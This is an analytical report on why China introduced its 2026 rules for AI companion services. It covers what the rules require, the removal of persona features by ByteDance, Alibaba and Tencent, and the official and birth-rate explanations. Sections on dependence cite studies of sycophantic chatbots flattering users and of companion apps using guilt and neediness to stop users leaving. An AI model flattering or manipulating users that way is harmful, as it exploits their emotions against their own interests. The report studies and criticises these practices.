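# Why China restricted AI companions in 2026: the official reasons, the birth-rate explanation and the social-control explanation

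## The July 2026 rules and the companions that were switched off

AI companions are chatbots that people use for ongoing emotional contact, in the role of a friend, partner or relative. China's first national rules for them, the Interim Measures for the Management of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services (the Measures), took effect on 15 July 2026. Around the same date, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, three of the country's largest technology companies, removed the features that many of their users had used to create AI partners. This report examines why the government introduced the rules and how anyone outside it could tell.

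People explain China's restrictions on AI companions in three ways. The government says the rules protect people from emotional dependence, self-harm and manipulation (the official rationale). The Wall Street Journal, The Economist and some Chinese users point to the country's falling marriages and births (the birth-rate explanation). Others suspect that the Communist Party wants to control what human-like AI may say to the people who confide in it (the social-control explanation). A government can have all of these reasons at once. Much of the public argument has rested on a mistaken idea of what the rules contain.

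### From draft to law

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC, 2025), published draft rules on 27 December 2025 and took comments until 25 January 2026. In February the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, described the draft as a large step beyond China's earlier AI rules, which had dealt mainly with online content. It added that the size of the step would depend on whether the draft covered only AI companions or virtually every chatbot.

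The CAC issued the final text on 10 April 2026 with four other bodies: the National Development and Reform Commission (which plans the economy), the Ministry of Public Security, the ministry for industry and information technology, and the national market regulator. Companies had three months to prepare.

According to a translation by the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa (2026), the Measures cover AI services for the public in China that imitate a person's personality, way of thinking and style of communication to provide continuing emotional interaction. Article 2 gives emotional care, companionship and support as examples. The Measures exclude customer service, question-answering, work assistants, study aids and research tools, but only if they involve no continuing emotional interaction.

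The legal commentator Zhang Ying (2026), in *From "Functional Drift" to "Cost Pressure"*, reads the definition as a test of a service's core purpose. On this reading, a chatbot falls under the rules if it aims to build and maintain an emotional relationship, not merely because it has a pleasant voice or some personality. The test is easy to apply to an app that sells virtual boyfriends, but much harder to apply to a general assistant, which the same person may ask for both spreadsheet formulas and comfort. Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line Between Tools and Relationships* (2026) calls the key phrase murky and notes that the rules leave much of the judgement to providers.

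### What providers must do

The rules ban AI romance outright only for minors. Article 14 prohibits providers from offering minors virtual partners, virtual relatives or similar intimate relationships. Children under 14 need the consent of a parent or guardian to use other human-like services. Providers must also identify minors and move them into a minor mode with time limits and periodic reminders of reality. Guardians must be able to receive risk alerts, see a summary of the child's use, block particular characters and limit spending.

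Adults may still have AI companions, including romantic ones, but the rules govern how companies run these services. Article 8(5) forbids providers to pander to users so heavily that they induce emotional dependence or addiction and damage users' real relationships. Translators disagree about this clause. City-Yuwa and the American law firm Latham & Watkins, in *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), read it as requiring harm to human relationships for a breach. The English version in *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026), a report in the state newspaper Economic Information Daily, puts "or" between inducing dependence and damaging relationships, so inducing dependence would be a breach by itself.

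Article 8 also bars emotional manipulation that pushes users into unreasonable decisions against their own interests, content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and certain political content. Under Article 10, a provider may not make it a goal of the service to replace social interaction, control users' psychology or induce addiction. It must also be able to warn of excessive dependence and guide users on emotional boundaries.

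Services must also tell users that they are talking to an AI and remind them of the time after every two hours of continuous use. Article 18 applies this reminder to everyone, although Latham & Watkins and Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026) tied it to users who show signs of dependence. Only an extra pop-up, which repeats that the content comes from an AI, depends on such signs. When a user asks to leave by button, voice or keyword, the service must stop promptly, and the companion may not keep talking to make the person stay.

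The duties become more intrusive in a crisis. A provider that notices extreme emotion must generate calming content and encourage the user to seek help. If the user clearly shows signs of suicide or self-harm, or faces a major financial loss, the provider must step in and contact a guardian or emergency contact, whose details it collects at registration. Companies must therefore monitor their users' emotional state fairly closely while also protecting their privacy.

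Along with its restrictions, the text includes Article 6, which encourages companies to extend human-like AI into companionship for the elderly, care for children, cultural uses and support for people with special needs.

A provider must file a safety assessment with the provincial internet regulator when it launches such a service or adds such a feature, and again when it reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active ones. App stores must check these filings. Where no other law sets a penalty, regulators can issue warnings, order corrections and make a company suspend new registrations. If the company refuses to comply, or the case is serious, they order it to stop the service and can add a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000). The fine rises to between 100,000 and 200,000 yuan if a breach has harmed someone's life or health. These fines are negligible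 for a company the size of ByteDance, so an order to stop the service is the more serious penalty.

### What Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao removed

All three companies run general assistants that let users create a custom persona, a character with its own role and way of speaking. On ByteDance's Doubao, each persona also kept a separate memory of its conversations, which is a large part of why people grew attached to them. Users created tutors and work helpers as well as romantic partners.

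Tencent acted first, removing the feature from its assistant Yuanbao on 30 June. ByteDance posted its notice for Doubao on the evening of Friday 3 July. It cited "product function adjustments" and said the agents would go offline on 15 July, according to IT Home's *Doubao Agents to Go Offline on 15 July* (2026). Users could read and save their old chats until 15 October, and ByteDance directed those who wanted a new character to Maoxiang, its separate companion app.

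Alibaba gave users of its assistant Qwen less notice, informing them on Saturday 4 July. The Next Web's *ByteDance and Alibaba kill custom AI companions as China's new rules bite* (2026) reported that Alibaba would remove human-like and user-built characters on 10 July, six days later, and the remaining agent functions on 15 July. Past conversations would disappear with them. Article 20 of the Measures requires a provider to tell users before it closes a service but sets no minimum period, so even six days could satisfy it.

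Caixin asked Alibaba and ByteDance to explain the decision and got no reply (*Alibaba, ByteDance Pull Persona Chatbots as China Tightens AI Rules*, 2026). Lv Qian reported that the companies had cited uncertainty about the new rules, for which regulators had not yet issued detailed standards (*ByteDance, Alibaba Rile Users With End to Human-Like AI Agent Features*, 2026).

Nobody outside the companies knows how many relationships ended. The Next Web's *Doubao's AI companions are gone* (2026) reported that Doubao had 382 million monthly users in May and Qwen had 167 million, but neither company has published a count of companions. The most recent figure is from 2024, when ByteDance reported more than 8 million agents on Doubao. That number includes tutors and helpers as well as companions, and Doubao then had only 26 million monthly users.

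Li Linlin, 24, had exchanged about 700,000 words with her AI boyfriend over two years. She told the Associated Press that she cried for days and never got to say goodbye (*Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations*, carried by ABC News, 2026). "It was like we were forced to be separated by our parents," she said. She knew about the replacement app but found it was not the same. Other users deleted the apps in protest, fed their saved chats into rival products to revive a partner, or urged one another to call the authorities.

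One case in Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026) is harder to place on either side of the argument. A woman surnamed Chen had modelled a Doubao character on her former boyfriend, using recordings of his voice, and exchanged more than 35,000 messages with it. She became addicted to the chats, and they made her cling to the past, which is close to the harm that the Measures describe. She still grieved when the character was shut down. She paid for a copy on another platform and would gladly pay Doubao to bring the original back.

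Users also complained that they could not take their companions with them. Article 16 of the Measures obliges providers to let users copy and delete their chat records, so The Next Web was not quite right to report that the Measures give users no right to take their data out. But no article requires providers to offer a way to move a character, with its accumulated memory, into another company's product.

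### The ban that did not happen

The July 2026 rules prohibit virtual partners only for minors, as the state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reported on the day the final text appeared. Companies themselves deleted the companions from their general assistants, after notices of days or weeks. Many readers abroad, however, met this story as a ban. The New York Sun's report, by Curl (2026), was titled *China Bans AI Companion Bots, Millions Bid Farewell to Virtual Partners*. When Fortune ran the Associated Press story, Fu's *'I still miss him'* (2026), its headline continued with "Beijing deletes their AI boyfriends overnight". These headlines are wrong on almost every point, and the "millions" in both is a guess.

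Companion apps for adults kept operating. Sixth Tone reported that after 15 July several of them gained users from Doubao and Qwen and began to ask for identity documents. In August a reporter for the People's Daily Overseas Edition tried EVE, MoMood and similar apps for *Drawing a Safety Boundary for "AI Companionship"* (2026). Adults could use them after entering a name, an identity number and an emergency contact's phone number. Some platforms blocked minors between ten at night and six in the morning. In November two university teachers wrote in Guangming Daily, in *Beware of AI Companionship Becoming an Emotional Necessity* (2026), that several apps in China let users create and talk to human-like characters.

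The rules led to the shutdowns even though no article ordered them. Two rivals closed the same feature by the day the Measures took effect, and Chinese state media linked the closures to compliance. The distinction between causing the shutdowns and ordering them may be little comfort to users, but it matters to anyone trying to infer what the government intended.

### How to look for a motive

Article 1 lists the aims of the rules as the healthy development of the services, national security, the public interest and the lawful rights of individuals and organisations. A CAC official quoted in *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction* (Jiang, 2026) also cited possible harm to minors, threats to online information security, risks to health and safety, and deeper ethical problems. Governments often mean what they announce, but one with a further, less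 presentable reason would probably have announced the same things, so these statements do little to rule out such a reason.

The text of the rules is better evidence because companies have to obey it. If officials wanted fewer adults in AI relationships, the rules would probably include provisions that make those relationships hard to get. The absence of such provisions counts against that motive, though not conclusively, because drafters compromise and a vague clause can have effects that nobody wanted to spell out. Differences between the December draft and the final Measures also help, because they show where somebody made a choice. It is hard to know who made it and why, since a company's complaint, another ministry's objection and a practical problem can all lead to the same edit.

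Officials' remarks outside the formal announcement can be stronger evidence of the motive, especially when the speaker helped draft the rules and was not addressing the public. Commentary in state media is weaker evidence because it shows which arguments the authorities are happy to see published, but not which ones influenced the drafters. The suspicions of users and foreign columnists are weaker still. They may be correct, but they are hypotheses about the motive, and repeating them does not make them evidence.

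Enforcement also shows officials' priorities. On 26 June, before the Measures took effect, Shanghai's internet regulator announced that a separate campaign against AI abuses had removed more than 14,000 agents. National Business Daily's *Doubao and Qwen to Take Agent Functions Offline* (2026) mentions "one-click undressing" and gambling among the targets. The regulator had also briefed nearly 100 platforms on the coming rules and pressed them to check minors' identities and guard against emotional dependence and inducements to spend. ByteDance chose to close Doubao's personas, and unless an official asked it to, the closure is better evidence of how the company judged its legal risk than of what Beijing wanted.

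A motive also differs from an effect. If the Measures led some people to give up an AI partner and a few of them later married, that would not show that anyone at the CAC intended to encourage marriage. Officials might also have hoped the rules would raise births, even if they turned out to have no influence on them. Evidence about how AI companions affect human relationships can make a motive more or less reasonable, but it cannot establish that the government had it.

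If something was the main motive, then without it the government would not have issued these rules, or would have issued very different ones. A contributing motive might only have brought one more ministry on board, sharpened a clause or moved the date forward. Five bodies issued the Measures, and they may not have agreed on why. Showing that worry about births or ideology played some part therefore takes much less evidence than showing that it was the main motive. Many confident statements on the subject do not make clear which they mean.

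## The official reasons: dependence, self-harm and manipulation

The Chinese government explained the Measures more than once, and its emphasis changed between April and July. When the CAC issued the final text on 10 April 2026, one of its officials said that human-like AI was spreading through cultural communication, childcare and company for the elderly, and that worries about it had grown too. Jiang and CGTN both reported these worries, but CGTN's list adds bias and, for minors, mentions only harm to their mental wellbeing. Neither account mentions marriage, births or loneliness. More surprisingly, neither mentions emotional dependence, although the official may have meant it by the "deeper ethical problems" in Jiang's list.

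The official also promised to balance development against security and to regulate in a "prudent and tiered" way. This is close to boilerplate, since the CAC used almost the same wording in its 2023 question-and-answer on the rules for generative AI.

By July dependence had become the most prominent reason. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026), published on the day the Measures took effect, opens with the aim of curbing emotional dependence on companion bots. In August the People's Daily Overseas Edition added "cognitive confusion", in which users stop distinguishing between a person and a machine. Nearly all its examples involved children. It quoted Zheng Qinghua, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, who divided the protections into reminders that the companion is an AI, safeguards against addiction and psychological harm, and limits on the use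 of personal data.

This shift changed the publicity more than the rules. The December draft already contained break reminders, interventions for addicted users and a right to leave a conversation, more than three months before the official spoke. That timing counts against the sceptical view that the shift was a search for a more appealing reason. Singer and Sheehan (2026) described the draft's target as addiction and other psychological harms in their Carnegie analysis, *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them*.

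### From video games to chatbots

Most of the tools in the Measures are older than AI companions. In 2021 China's press and publication regulator limited under-18s to one hour of online gaming, from 8 to 9 p.m., on Fridays, weekends and public holidays. Schools restrict phones, and mobile internet providers must offer a "minor mode" that parents can switch on. Singer and Sheehan see the Measures as the first use of these anti-addiction tools on AI.

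The CAC had already addressed dependence in April 2023, when its draft rules for generative AI would have required providers to keep users from relying too heavily on generated content or becoming addicted to it. The final version, in force from August 2023, narrowed this duty to minors. Singer and Sheehan call the clause vague and note that neither details nor enforcement followed. The CAC does not seem to have considered the issue central. Its Q&A on the rules listed false information, misuse of personal information, data security and discrimination, but not addiction, as the problems that had prompted them.

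American lawsuits then blamed chatbots for deaths. In February 2024 Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself after months of conversation with a character on Character.AI, an app where users talk to invented personalities. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google that October. She alleged that her son had become deeply attached to the character and that it had subtly encouraged his suicidal thoughts. The parties settled in early 2026, so no court ruled on whether the chatbot had caused his death. In another case, the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced the delusions of a Connecticut man who killed his mother and himself.

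According to Singer and Sheehan, people in Chinese policy circles often cite the Character.AI case, and this attention brought the subject into the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0. TC260, the standards committee that works with the CAC, released the nonbinding Framework in September 2025. It lists "addiction and dependence on anthropomorphic interaction AI products" among the technology's risks, along with the products' power to influence what users do. The CAC published its draft about three months later, after California had passed its own companion law.

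This record supports the official rationale better than any press statement. TC260 wrote the concern about dependence into a technical document before there were draft rules to defend, and well before any user lost a companion. The record doesn't rule out other motives. An agency that already has tools against addiction will probably use them whatever it dislikes about a new product, and the Framework also mentions views of childbearing. But a hidden motive isn't needed to explain why the rules address dependence.

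China never limited how long adults may play video games, but the Measures' two-hour reminder and clause on emotional dependence protect users of any age. Xin Yanyan, a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, offers a reason for this wider reach in *Value Embedding and Procedural Defence* (2026), which compares the Chinese draft with American state laws. In her reading, the American laws let users decide the shape of an AI relationship and intervene only at extremes such as suicide, while the Chinese draft treats users as vulnerable and artificial intimacy as a risk to social relationships and values as well as to the individual. Her account is sympathetic to the Chinese draft, and the concerns it describes already extend beyond health.

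### The evidence from China

Chinese officials cite self-harm as a reason for the restrictions, but they have offered the public few Chinese cases. In their *Quick Comment* on the draft for the law firm Han Kun, Jia and Long (2026) wrote that extreme incidents reported in the media had made regulation more urgent, but they did not say which incidents they meant. In CTILS's *China's Initiative to Regulate Anthropomorphic AI* (2026), Atticus Zhao and Dannie Sima of the law firm King & Wood Mallesons describe a teenager in China who became addicted to a chatbot and harmed herself, influenced by its suggestive conversations. They give no date or place, which makes the case hard to check. In February, Singer and Sheehan wrote that China had not yet had incidents as publicised as the American ones.

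State media relied more on surveys. In 2025 Sun Hongyan and her team at the China Youth and Children Research Center questioned more than 8,500 primary and secondary pupils in seven provinces and cities. Over 60 percent had used AI, nearly half turned to it when something troubled them, and more than 20 percent wanted to talk only to AI. Xinhua printed this last figure as a general preference. Dong Bihui (2026), in *Drawing a Red Line for AI's "Human Touch"*, a commentary for Zhejiang Daily, tied it to moments when the pupils had worries. The difference is considerable, because many children who would rather not discuss a bad mark with their parents still want human company.

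Dong also cites a survey of more than 40,000 pupils by a team at Wenzhou Kangning Hospital, in which about 13 percent used AI so much that it disrupted their normal lives. This comes closer to measuring harm, but the survey covers AI in general, so it would include pupils who compulsively ask chatbots for homework answers.

The People's Daily Overseas Edition reported on a mother, Liu Qin (a pseudonym), who said that her son began talking to an AI before he started school and was soon chatting late into the night. He lost interest in playing outdoors, became short-tempered and confided less in his family. Once, when another parent warned him that he was too near the edge of some steps, he took offence and thought the adult was meddling. His mother blamed the AI for always going along with him. She may be right, but small children lose their tempers for many reasons, and one family's experience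 is not enough to show that the AI was the cause.

The Chinese evidence shows that many children confide in AI and that some use it too much. There is much less evidence about adults, whose AI companions caused most of the argument in July. The woman who told Sixth Tone that she had become addicted to an AI copy of her former boyfriend is one of the few adults to describe the harm in her own words.

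### How a pleasant conversation becomes harmful

Xin also gave one of the fuller accounts of how dependence develops, in an interview for Legal Affairs Reference's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026). The account begins with a companion that is always available and nearly always agrees. Wang Zhechen, a psychology researcher at Fudan, told Xinhua that children and older people become attached more easily because AI is endlessly patient and compliant. A second-year middle school pupil told the People's Daily reporter that with AI he did not have to be afraid of being blamed.

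Experiments support this first link. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than human advisers did. In their two experiments with 1,604 people, participants who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became surer they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted that model more and were more willing to use it again, so a company that follows its users' ratings will drift towards flattery without planning to. Article 8(5), the clause against pandering, addresses this step.

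People confide in an agreeable listener. Xin argues that users gradually tell the companion everything, from daily habits to innermost thoughts, and that the system can use what it learns to find their emotional weak spots. Sang Jitao, a professor at Beijing Jiaotong University, told Cui (2026), in *Human-like AI Interaction Services Must Not Cross the Red Line*, that long-term memory combined with a fixed character makes users feel they are talking to a real person. He linked the closures at Doubao and Qwen to those two features.

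The Measures let people confide in AI companions but restrict what companies can do with the chats. A company needs separate consent to train models on sensitive personal data from the chats, and it generally may not share them with others without consent. These rules protect a user's secrets from other parties, but the companion can still remember those secrets and bring them up at the right moment, unless doing so amounts to manipulation under Article 8.

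Xin says that over time the user enters a closed loop, which she calls "emotional solipsism", where no other person corrects the user's view. Sun describes a similar cycle in children, in which the more the AI accommodates them, the less they can bear the friction of real relationships and the more they go back to the AI. Article 10's duty to warn of excessive dependence and the ban on virtual partners for minors both target this stage.

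The reminder that the companion is an AI looks like a weaker remedy, because most adults who love a chatbot already know it is one. Yao Rong, a professor of education at East China Normal University, told the People's Daily Overseas Edition that a child may gradually stop caring whether the other party is a machine and care more about getting a response. He still defends reminders and time limits as part of a duty of care that lasts as long as the conversations do. But he added that pop-ups alone do not fulfil a company's duty, and that regulators should look at whether the design keeps people talking.

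Attachment leads to longer sessions, which Article 18 addresses by requiring a notice after two hours. Users can dismiss the notice and continue.

The clearest evidence of commercial manipulation comes from how companion apps respond when users say goodbye. Xin mentions foreign research in which chatbots made users feel guilty for leaving. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how six popular companion apps answered 1,200 goodbyes, 200 on each. Five of the apps, including Talkie, made by the Shanghai company MiniMax, used tactics such as guilt, neediness or hints that the user was about to miss something, in 37 percent of cases on average. The sixth, a wellness service called Flourish, never used them, so the technology does not make this behaviour unavoidable.

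The same researchers then tested these farewells on 3,300 American adults. The most effective ones raised engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment, and many of them wrote back to protest. The Measures address this practice directly by requiring a service to stop promptly when the user asks to leave. Of the provisions on dependence, this one best matches a workable remedy to a documented practice.

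The last harms in this chain are bad decisions and crises. Discussing companion robots in Legal Daily's *How "Mechanical Companions" Can Pass the Ethics and Safety Test* (2026), Zhang Li, a law professor in Chongqing, said Article 8's ban on emotional manipulation means a company should not exploit a user's illness or age to get them to spend unreasonably or transfer property. Providers must also step in when a user shows clear signs of suicide, a duty that would have applied to a case like Setzer's if the system had recognised the danger in time.

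### What the trials found

Evidence for single links does not establish that companions leave people worse off overall. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), at MIT and OpenAI, ran the largest early test of whether they do, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They assigned 981 adults to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks. Some participants typed, while others spoke to ChatGPT and heard it reply in a neutral or an engaging voice. The researchers also varied whether the conversations were personal, impersonal or open-ended.

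In the trial, personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones but tended to make them less emotionally dependent. Voice seemed to help at first, but the advantage faded among heavy users. The clearest pattern was that people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable at the end. Headlines mostly concerned this pattern, but the trial does not establish that heavier use caused it, because the researchers randomly assigned only the type of chatbot and participants decided how long to talk. Lonely people may have talked longer. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot.

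Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) addressed part of this problem in *Neural Steering Vectors Reveal Dose and Exposure-Dependent Impacts of Human-AI Relationships*. They altered a model internally to make versions that sought a relationship with the user to different degrees, and randomly assigned these versions in trials with 3,532 people. Over four weeks, participants came to enjoy the relationship-seeking versions less, but showed growing signs of attachment and a growing wish for AI companionship in future. Wanting something more while liking it less is a recognised mark of addiction. A month of use had no discernible benefit for participants' psychological or social health.

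The study by Kirk and colleagues is probably the best experimental support for the official rationale, because it shows that a design choice can produce attachment. It is much weaker evidence of harm, since it found only a lack of benefit, not the isolation and crises that Chinese officials describe.

Other experiments found that companions help. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2025) reported that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching videos. The relief recurred daily over a week and came largely from feeling heard. However, a week was too short for lasting dependence to become apparent. De Freitas also led the work on manipulative goodbyes, and the two findings are compatible because a product can comfort people and still be designed to keep them from leaving.

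Which users are at risk may matter more than the average effect. For *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), Yutong Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,131 Character.AI users and examined chats that some of them donated. People with fewer human ties were more likely to seek companionship from the app. Those who used it for companionship reported lower wellbeing, particularly if they used it heavily, disclosed a lot and had little support from other people. The survey cannot show whether the app lowered their wellbeing or whether people who were already unhappy turned to it. Either way, the people most exposed include isolated adults as much as children.

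The Measures do not sort users this way. Dong and Wang (2026), in *Precise Regulation of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services*, criticise them for using a single standard to decide who is vulnerable, and propose that mental condition count too. Their proposal follows the evidence more closely than the current rules do, but it would require companies to judge the mental health of millions of customers, which many users would find more alarming than a pop-up.

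None of these trials included children, for whom the Measures are strictest, and the participants were mostly Americans and Britons who talked to an unfamiliar chatbot for some weeks. A companion that a user has shaped over two years could do more good or more harm than the trials found. The case for the rules is therefore strong on manipulative design, fair on dependence and weak on lasting injury to adults. The gaps in the evidence are no reason to doubt that officials believed the case, since regulators often act on a few terrible incidents and a plausible mechanism. China limited children's gaming, for example, on evidence that researchers still dispute.

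### Losing a companion

If dependence is as serious as the government says, suddenly removing a companion should hurt the most dependent users most, which is awkward for the official rationale. Research from outside China suggests that the distress is real. In February 2023 the American company behind the companion app Replika removed erotic role-play from it. *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) found that users felt their companion had lost its identity, mourned it and valued the altered version less. Doubao and Qwen users lost more than Replika users did, because they lost the whole character.

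The grief is also evidence of the attachment that the rules describe. But a regulator worried about users losing a companion could have required companies to phase it out or offer support when it closes, and the Measures require only notice. The most likely explanation is that the drafters focused on how companies run companions and gave little thought to companies abandoning them.

In his interview with Cui, Huang Wenhong, of a state research institute for the electronics industry, responded to worries about the closures by saying that the rules are guardrails rather than brakes. He expected higher costs and fewer low-quality or sexually suggestive agents at first, then better conditions for products that follow the rules, including companions for the elderly. His response addresses a complaint about the industry but offers little to users whose companions disappeared in July.

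A second objection is that the rules do not reduce loneliness. In *China’s crackdown on AI companions won’t fill the emotional void*, Phoebe Zhang (2026) argues that policymakers should do more than address misuse superficially and should find ways to support the people who turn to AI for comfort. She has tried AI relationships herself and liked the chance to live out other lives.

In the CAC's defence, an internet regulator can order companies to change their products, but it can't give lonely people human company. The government has not rejected AI companionship on principle. Dong and Wang point out that in 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, called for faster development of "companion-type" AI applications. *New rules to reduce emotional dependency on AI* (2026), published in Beijing Review, gives a gentler example of AI company. Chen Xiulan, a 78-year-old retired teacher in Changchun,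 talks to her smart speaker every day. She asks it about the weather and what to wear, and thanks it for the answer. These exchanges are pleasant, but they don't show much about whether AI can relieve loneliness.

Liu Xiaochun, a law professor in Beijing, told Xinhua that AI companion services should encourage users who confuse an AI relationship with a human one to spend more time with friends and family. One of the women in Zhang's column had already tried talking to people, but they called her melodramatic when she complained about her misfortunes, and only the AI listened.

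## Who says the rules are about births, and on what evidence

The Economist raised the birth-rate explanation in an article that appears to date from the spring of 2025, months before the CAC published the December draft. Several large news organisations have since connected AI companions with China's low birth rate, but they have made two different claims. The first is that people who are happy with a chatbot may not marry, which the government would dislike. The second is that the government restricted chatbots so that more people would marry and have children. The first claim can be true while the second is false, but much of the coverage fails to distinguish them.

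### An effect the government would dislike

The Economist's *Young Chinese are turning to AI chatbots for friendship and love* is mostly about users. It opens with Ms Zhong, 32, and the "perfect boyfriend" she created on an app called Wow, and attributes the trend to better technology, the cost of dating and loneliness. Births come up only at the end, where The Economist calls the total fertility rate "perhaps a bigger worry" for the government than harmful uses of the technology. That rate, the number of children a woman would have if current birth rates at each age held throughout her life, was 1.0 in 2024. The Economist concludes that the birth rate will not benefit if young people find solace in AI partners.

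The Economist cited no official, document or expert for this worry, and China did not yet have any rules on companions for it to explain. It was a reasonable guess about what a government facing a low birth rate would object to. The same article mentions users who noticed their companions' replies becoming less emotional. They suspected that the authorities were behind the change, out of concern about possible harm, not births.

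In February 2026, two months after the draft came out, The New York Times reported that the Communist Party wants young women to put marriage and babies first. According to the article, reprinted in The Star as *Women are falling in love with AI. It's a problem for Beijing*, many are finding romance with chatbots instead, which complicates the government's efforts to reverse the fall in population. These statements describe an effect of chatbot romance, not a motive for the rules. The Times attributed the regulators' warning against services designed to replace social interaction to the rapid spread of AI. Its summary of the draft covers unhealthy dependence and self-harm but not births.

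One sentence in the article goes further. Hong Shen, who studies AI users in China and the United States at Carnegie Mellon University, noted that the government's obsession with low birth rates "may also be fueling a broader AI rethinking". She was discussing why monthly downloads of two leading companion apps, Xingye and Maoxiang, had fallen by about 95 percent from their peak the year before. Her other explanation was that users had found general assistants better for personal conversations. Shen's remark is about the government's thinking, but it is tentative, and she specializes more in AI users than in the officials who regulate AI.

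### The marriage market

In the week before the Measures took effect, some headlines presented them as aimed at women. The website ChinaTechNews reposted the commentary *China can ban AI boyfriends. It can't make men listen* (2026) on 10 July, and on 12 July it carried the article *Beijing wants women to give up AI bots as boyfriends* (2026). The Measures apply to both men and women. It is also uncertain whether AI romance is mainly a women's pursuit, since The Economist had found that users of companion apps were split almost equally between the sexes.

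The Wall Street Journal then focused on births in an article published in the week of 15 July, *China Wants More Babies—So It's Cracking Down on Chatbot Love Affairs*. The title presents the motive as certain, but the evidence that other outlets took from the article was only a few sentences from Matt Sheehan, the Carnegie researcher who had analysed the December draft with Scott Singer.

*China Is Cracking Down on AI Companions* (Dupré, 2026), an article on the technology site Futurism, has the fullest version of Sheehan's remarks. He said that "they", evidently the Chinese authorities, dislike the idea of much of the population having deep emotional relationships with chatbots. Such relationships, he said, could take people "out of the marriage market", harm them psychologically, and lead to addiction, dependency and "a whole bunch of other social ills". He added that the authorities want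 people in real-world relationships. He then asked whether one could imagine 15 million Chinese women saying, three or four years from now, that they have a chatbot for a partner "and therefore they're not having kids".

Sheehan, who follows Chinese AI policy for a living, makes a claim about what the government wants, which the earlier articles do not. That makes his claim the best evidence in the press for the birth-rate explanation. But as quoted, he did not refer to an official, a meeting or a document, or say that worry about marriage had produced any particular rule. His most striking remark, about the 15 million women, is a question about an imagined future.

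The Economist returned to the subject on 16 July with *China wants to end AI romances*. The title goes well beyond the Measures, which let adults keep their AI romances. Dupré cites the article, along with the Journal, for the claim that worry about births is one of Beijing's "core motivations", but she quotes nothing from the article, so her account doesn't provide a second source besides Sheehan.

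### Sheehan in February and in July

Five months earlier, Sheehan had explained the same rules without mentioning marriage or births. A February article by Singer and Sheehan traced the December draft to worries about addiction and suicide.

The two accounts can both be right. Sheehan's July remark repeats the reasons he gave in February (addiction, dependency and psychological harm) and adds marriage. In the February article, Singer and Sheehan also wrote that China was moving to address "a broader range of societal risks", and the Chinese government would certainly count fewer marriages as a risk to society.

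The difference may also come from Sheehan's purpose each time. In February he and Singer were tracing where a draft had come from and what it would require of companies, using evidence a reader could check, such as earlier regulations, court cases and a published framework. In July he was describing the authorities' attitude to a possible future. An official could write a clause on dependence because of a suicide in Florida and also dislike the thought of millions of women choosing chatbots over husbands.

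Sheehan may have learned something new between February and July, or the Journal may have asked him about births. Neither would make the accounts contradictory, but his July remark would be stronger evidence if he had learned something new.

Even so, if people in Chinese policy circles had been citing births as the main reason for the draft, Singer and Sheehan would probably have heard this and reported it in February. The two set out to explain what worried the Chinese authorities, and Carnegie's China AI Initiative, which they direct, uses Chinese-language sources and fieldwork. They could more easily have missed a secondary reason, or left it out as too speculative. Taken together, Sheehan's accounts fit a contributing motive better than a main one.

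### How the claim hardened

Some birth-rate headlines had no visible evidence behind them except timing. On 16 July the Pakistani newspaper The News International published *China targets AI companion chatbots as birth rates crisis deepens* (2026). The article's first sentence gives a different aim, to protect people from the harms of virtual romance. The link to births comes from the headline and a line beneath it, which reports that China's population fell in 2025 for the fourth year in a row.

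Fox Business hedged its coverage. Its headline, *China cracks down on chatbot romances as birthrate crisis worsens* (Compton, 2026), ends with the word "report" and joins the two events with "as", which suggests a cause without asserting one. The text, which ChinaTechNews reposted as *China targets chatbot romances as population crisis deepens* (2026), uses "reportedly" for Beijing's concern about real-world relationships. However, it ends Sheehan's first quotation at "marriage market" and paraphrases the part about addiction and dependency, so the direct quotations emphasize marriage and children.

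Dupré's article for Futurism went further in its headline, which includes the words "Because Not Enough Babies Are Being Born". She opened by writing that China wants more children and is willing to kill off AI companions to get them. She is milder in the rest of the article, where she calls births one core motivation among others and also discusses the psychological risks of intimate relationships with chatbots.

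The headline in the Indian site ThePrint, *China has banned AI companions. Will it help boost fertility rates?* (2026), asks only whether the ban will raise births, but the article presents that as an aim. It says "Beijing's motives go beyond mental health" and credits the Journal with finding that the government wants people to stop dating machines and have babies. It also changes Sheehan's vague "they" to "regulators". This matters because a dislike of AI romance among Party leaders would not show that the officials who wrote the rules shared the concern. ThePrint then calls the logic of the rules "explicit" and lists anti-addiction systems, usage reminders and an easy exit, but these provisions address dependence and would make sense whatever the birth rate.

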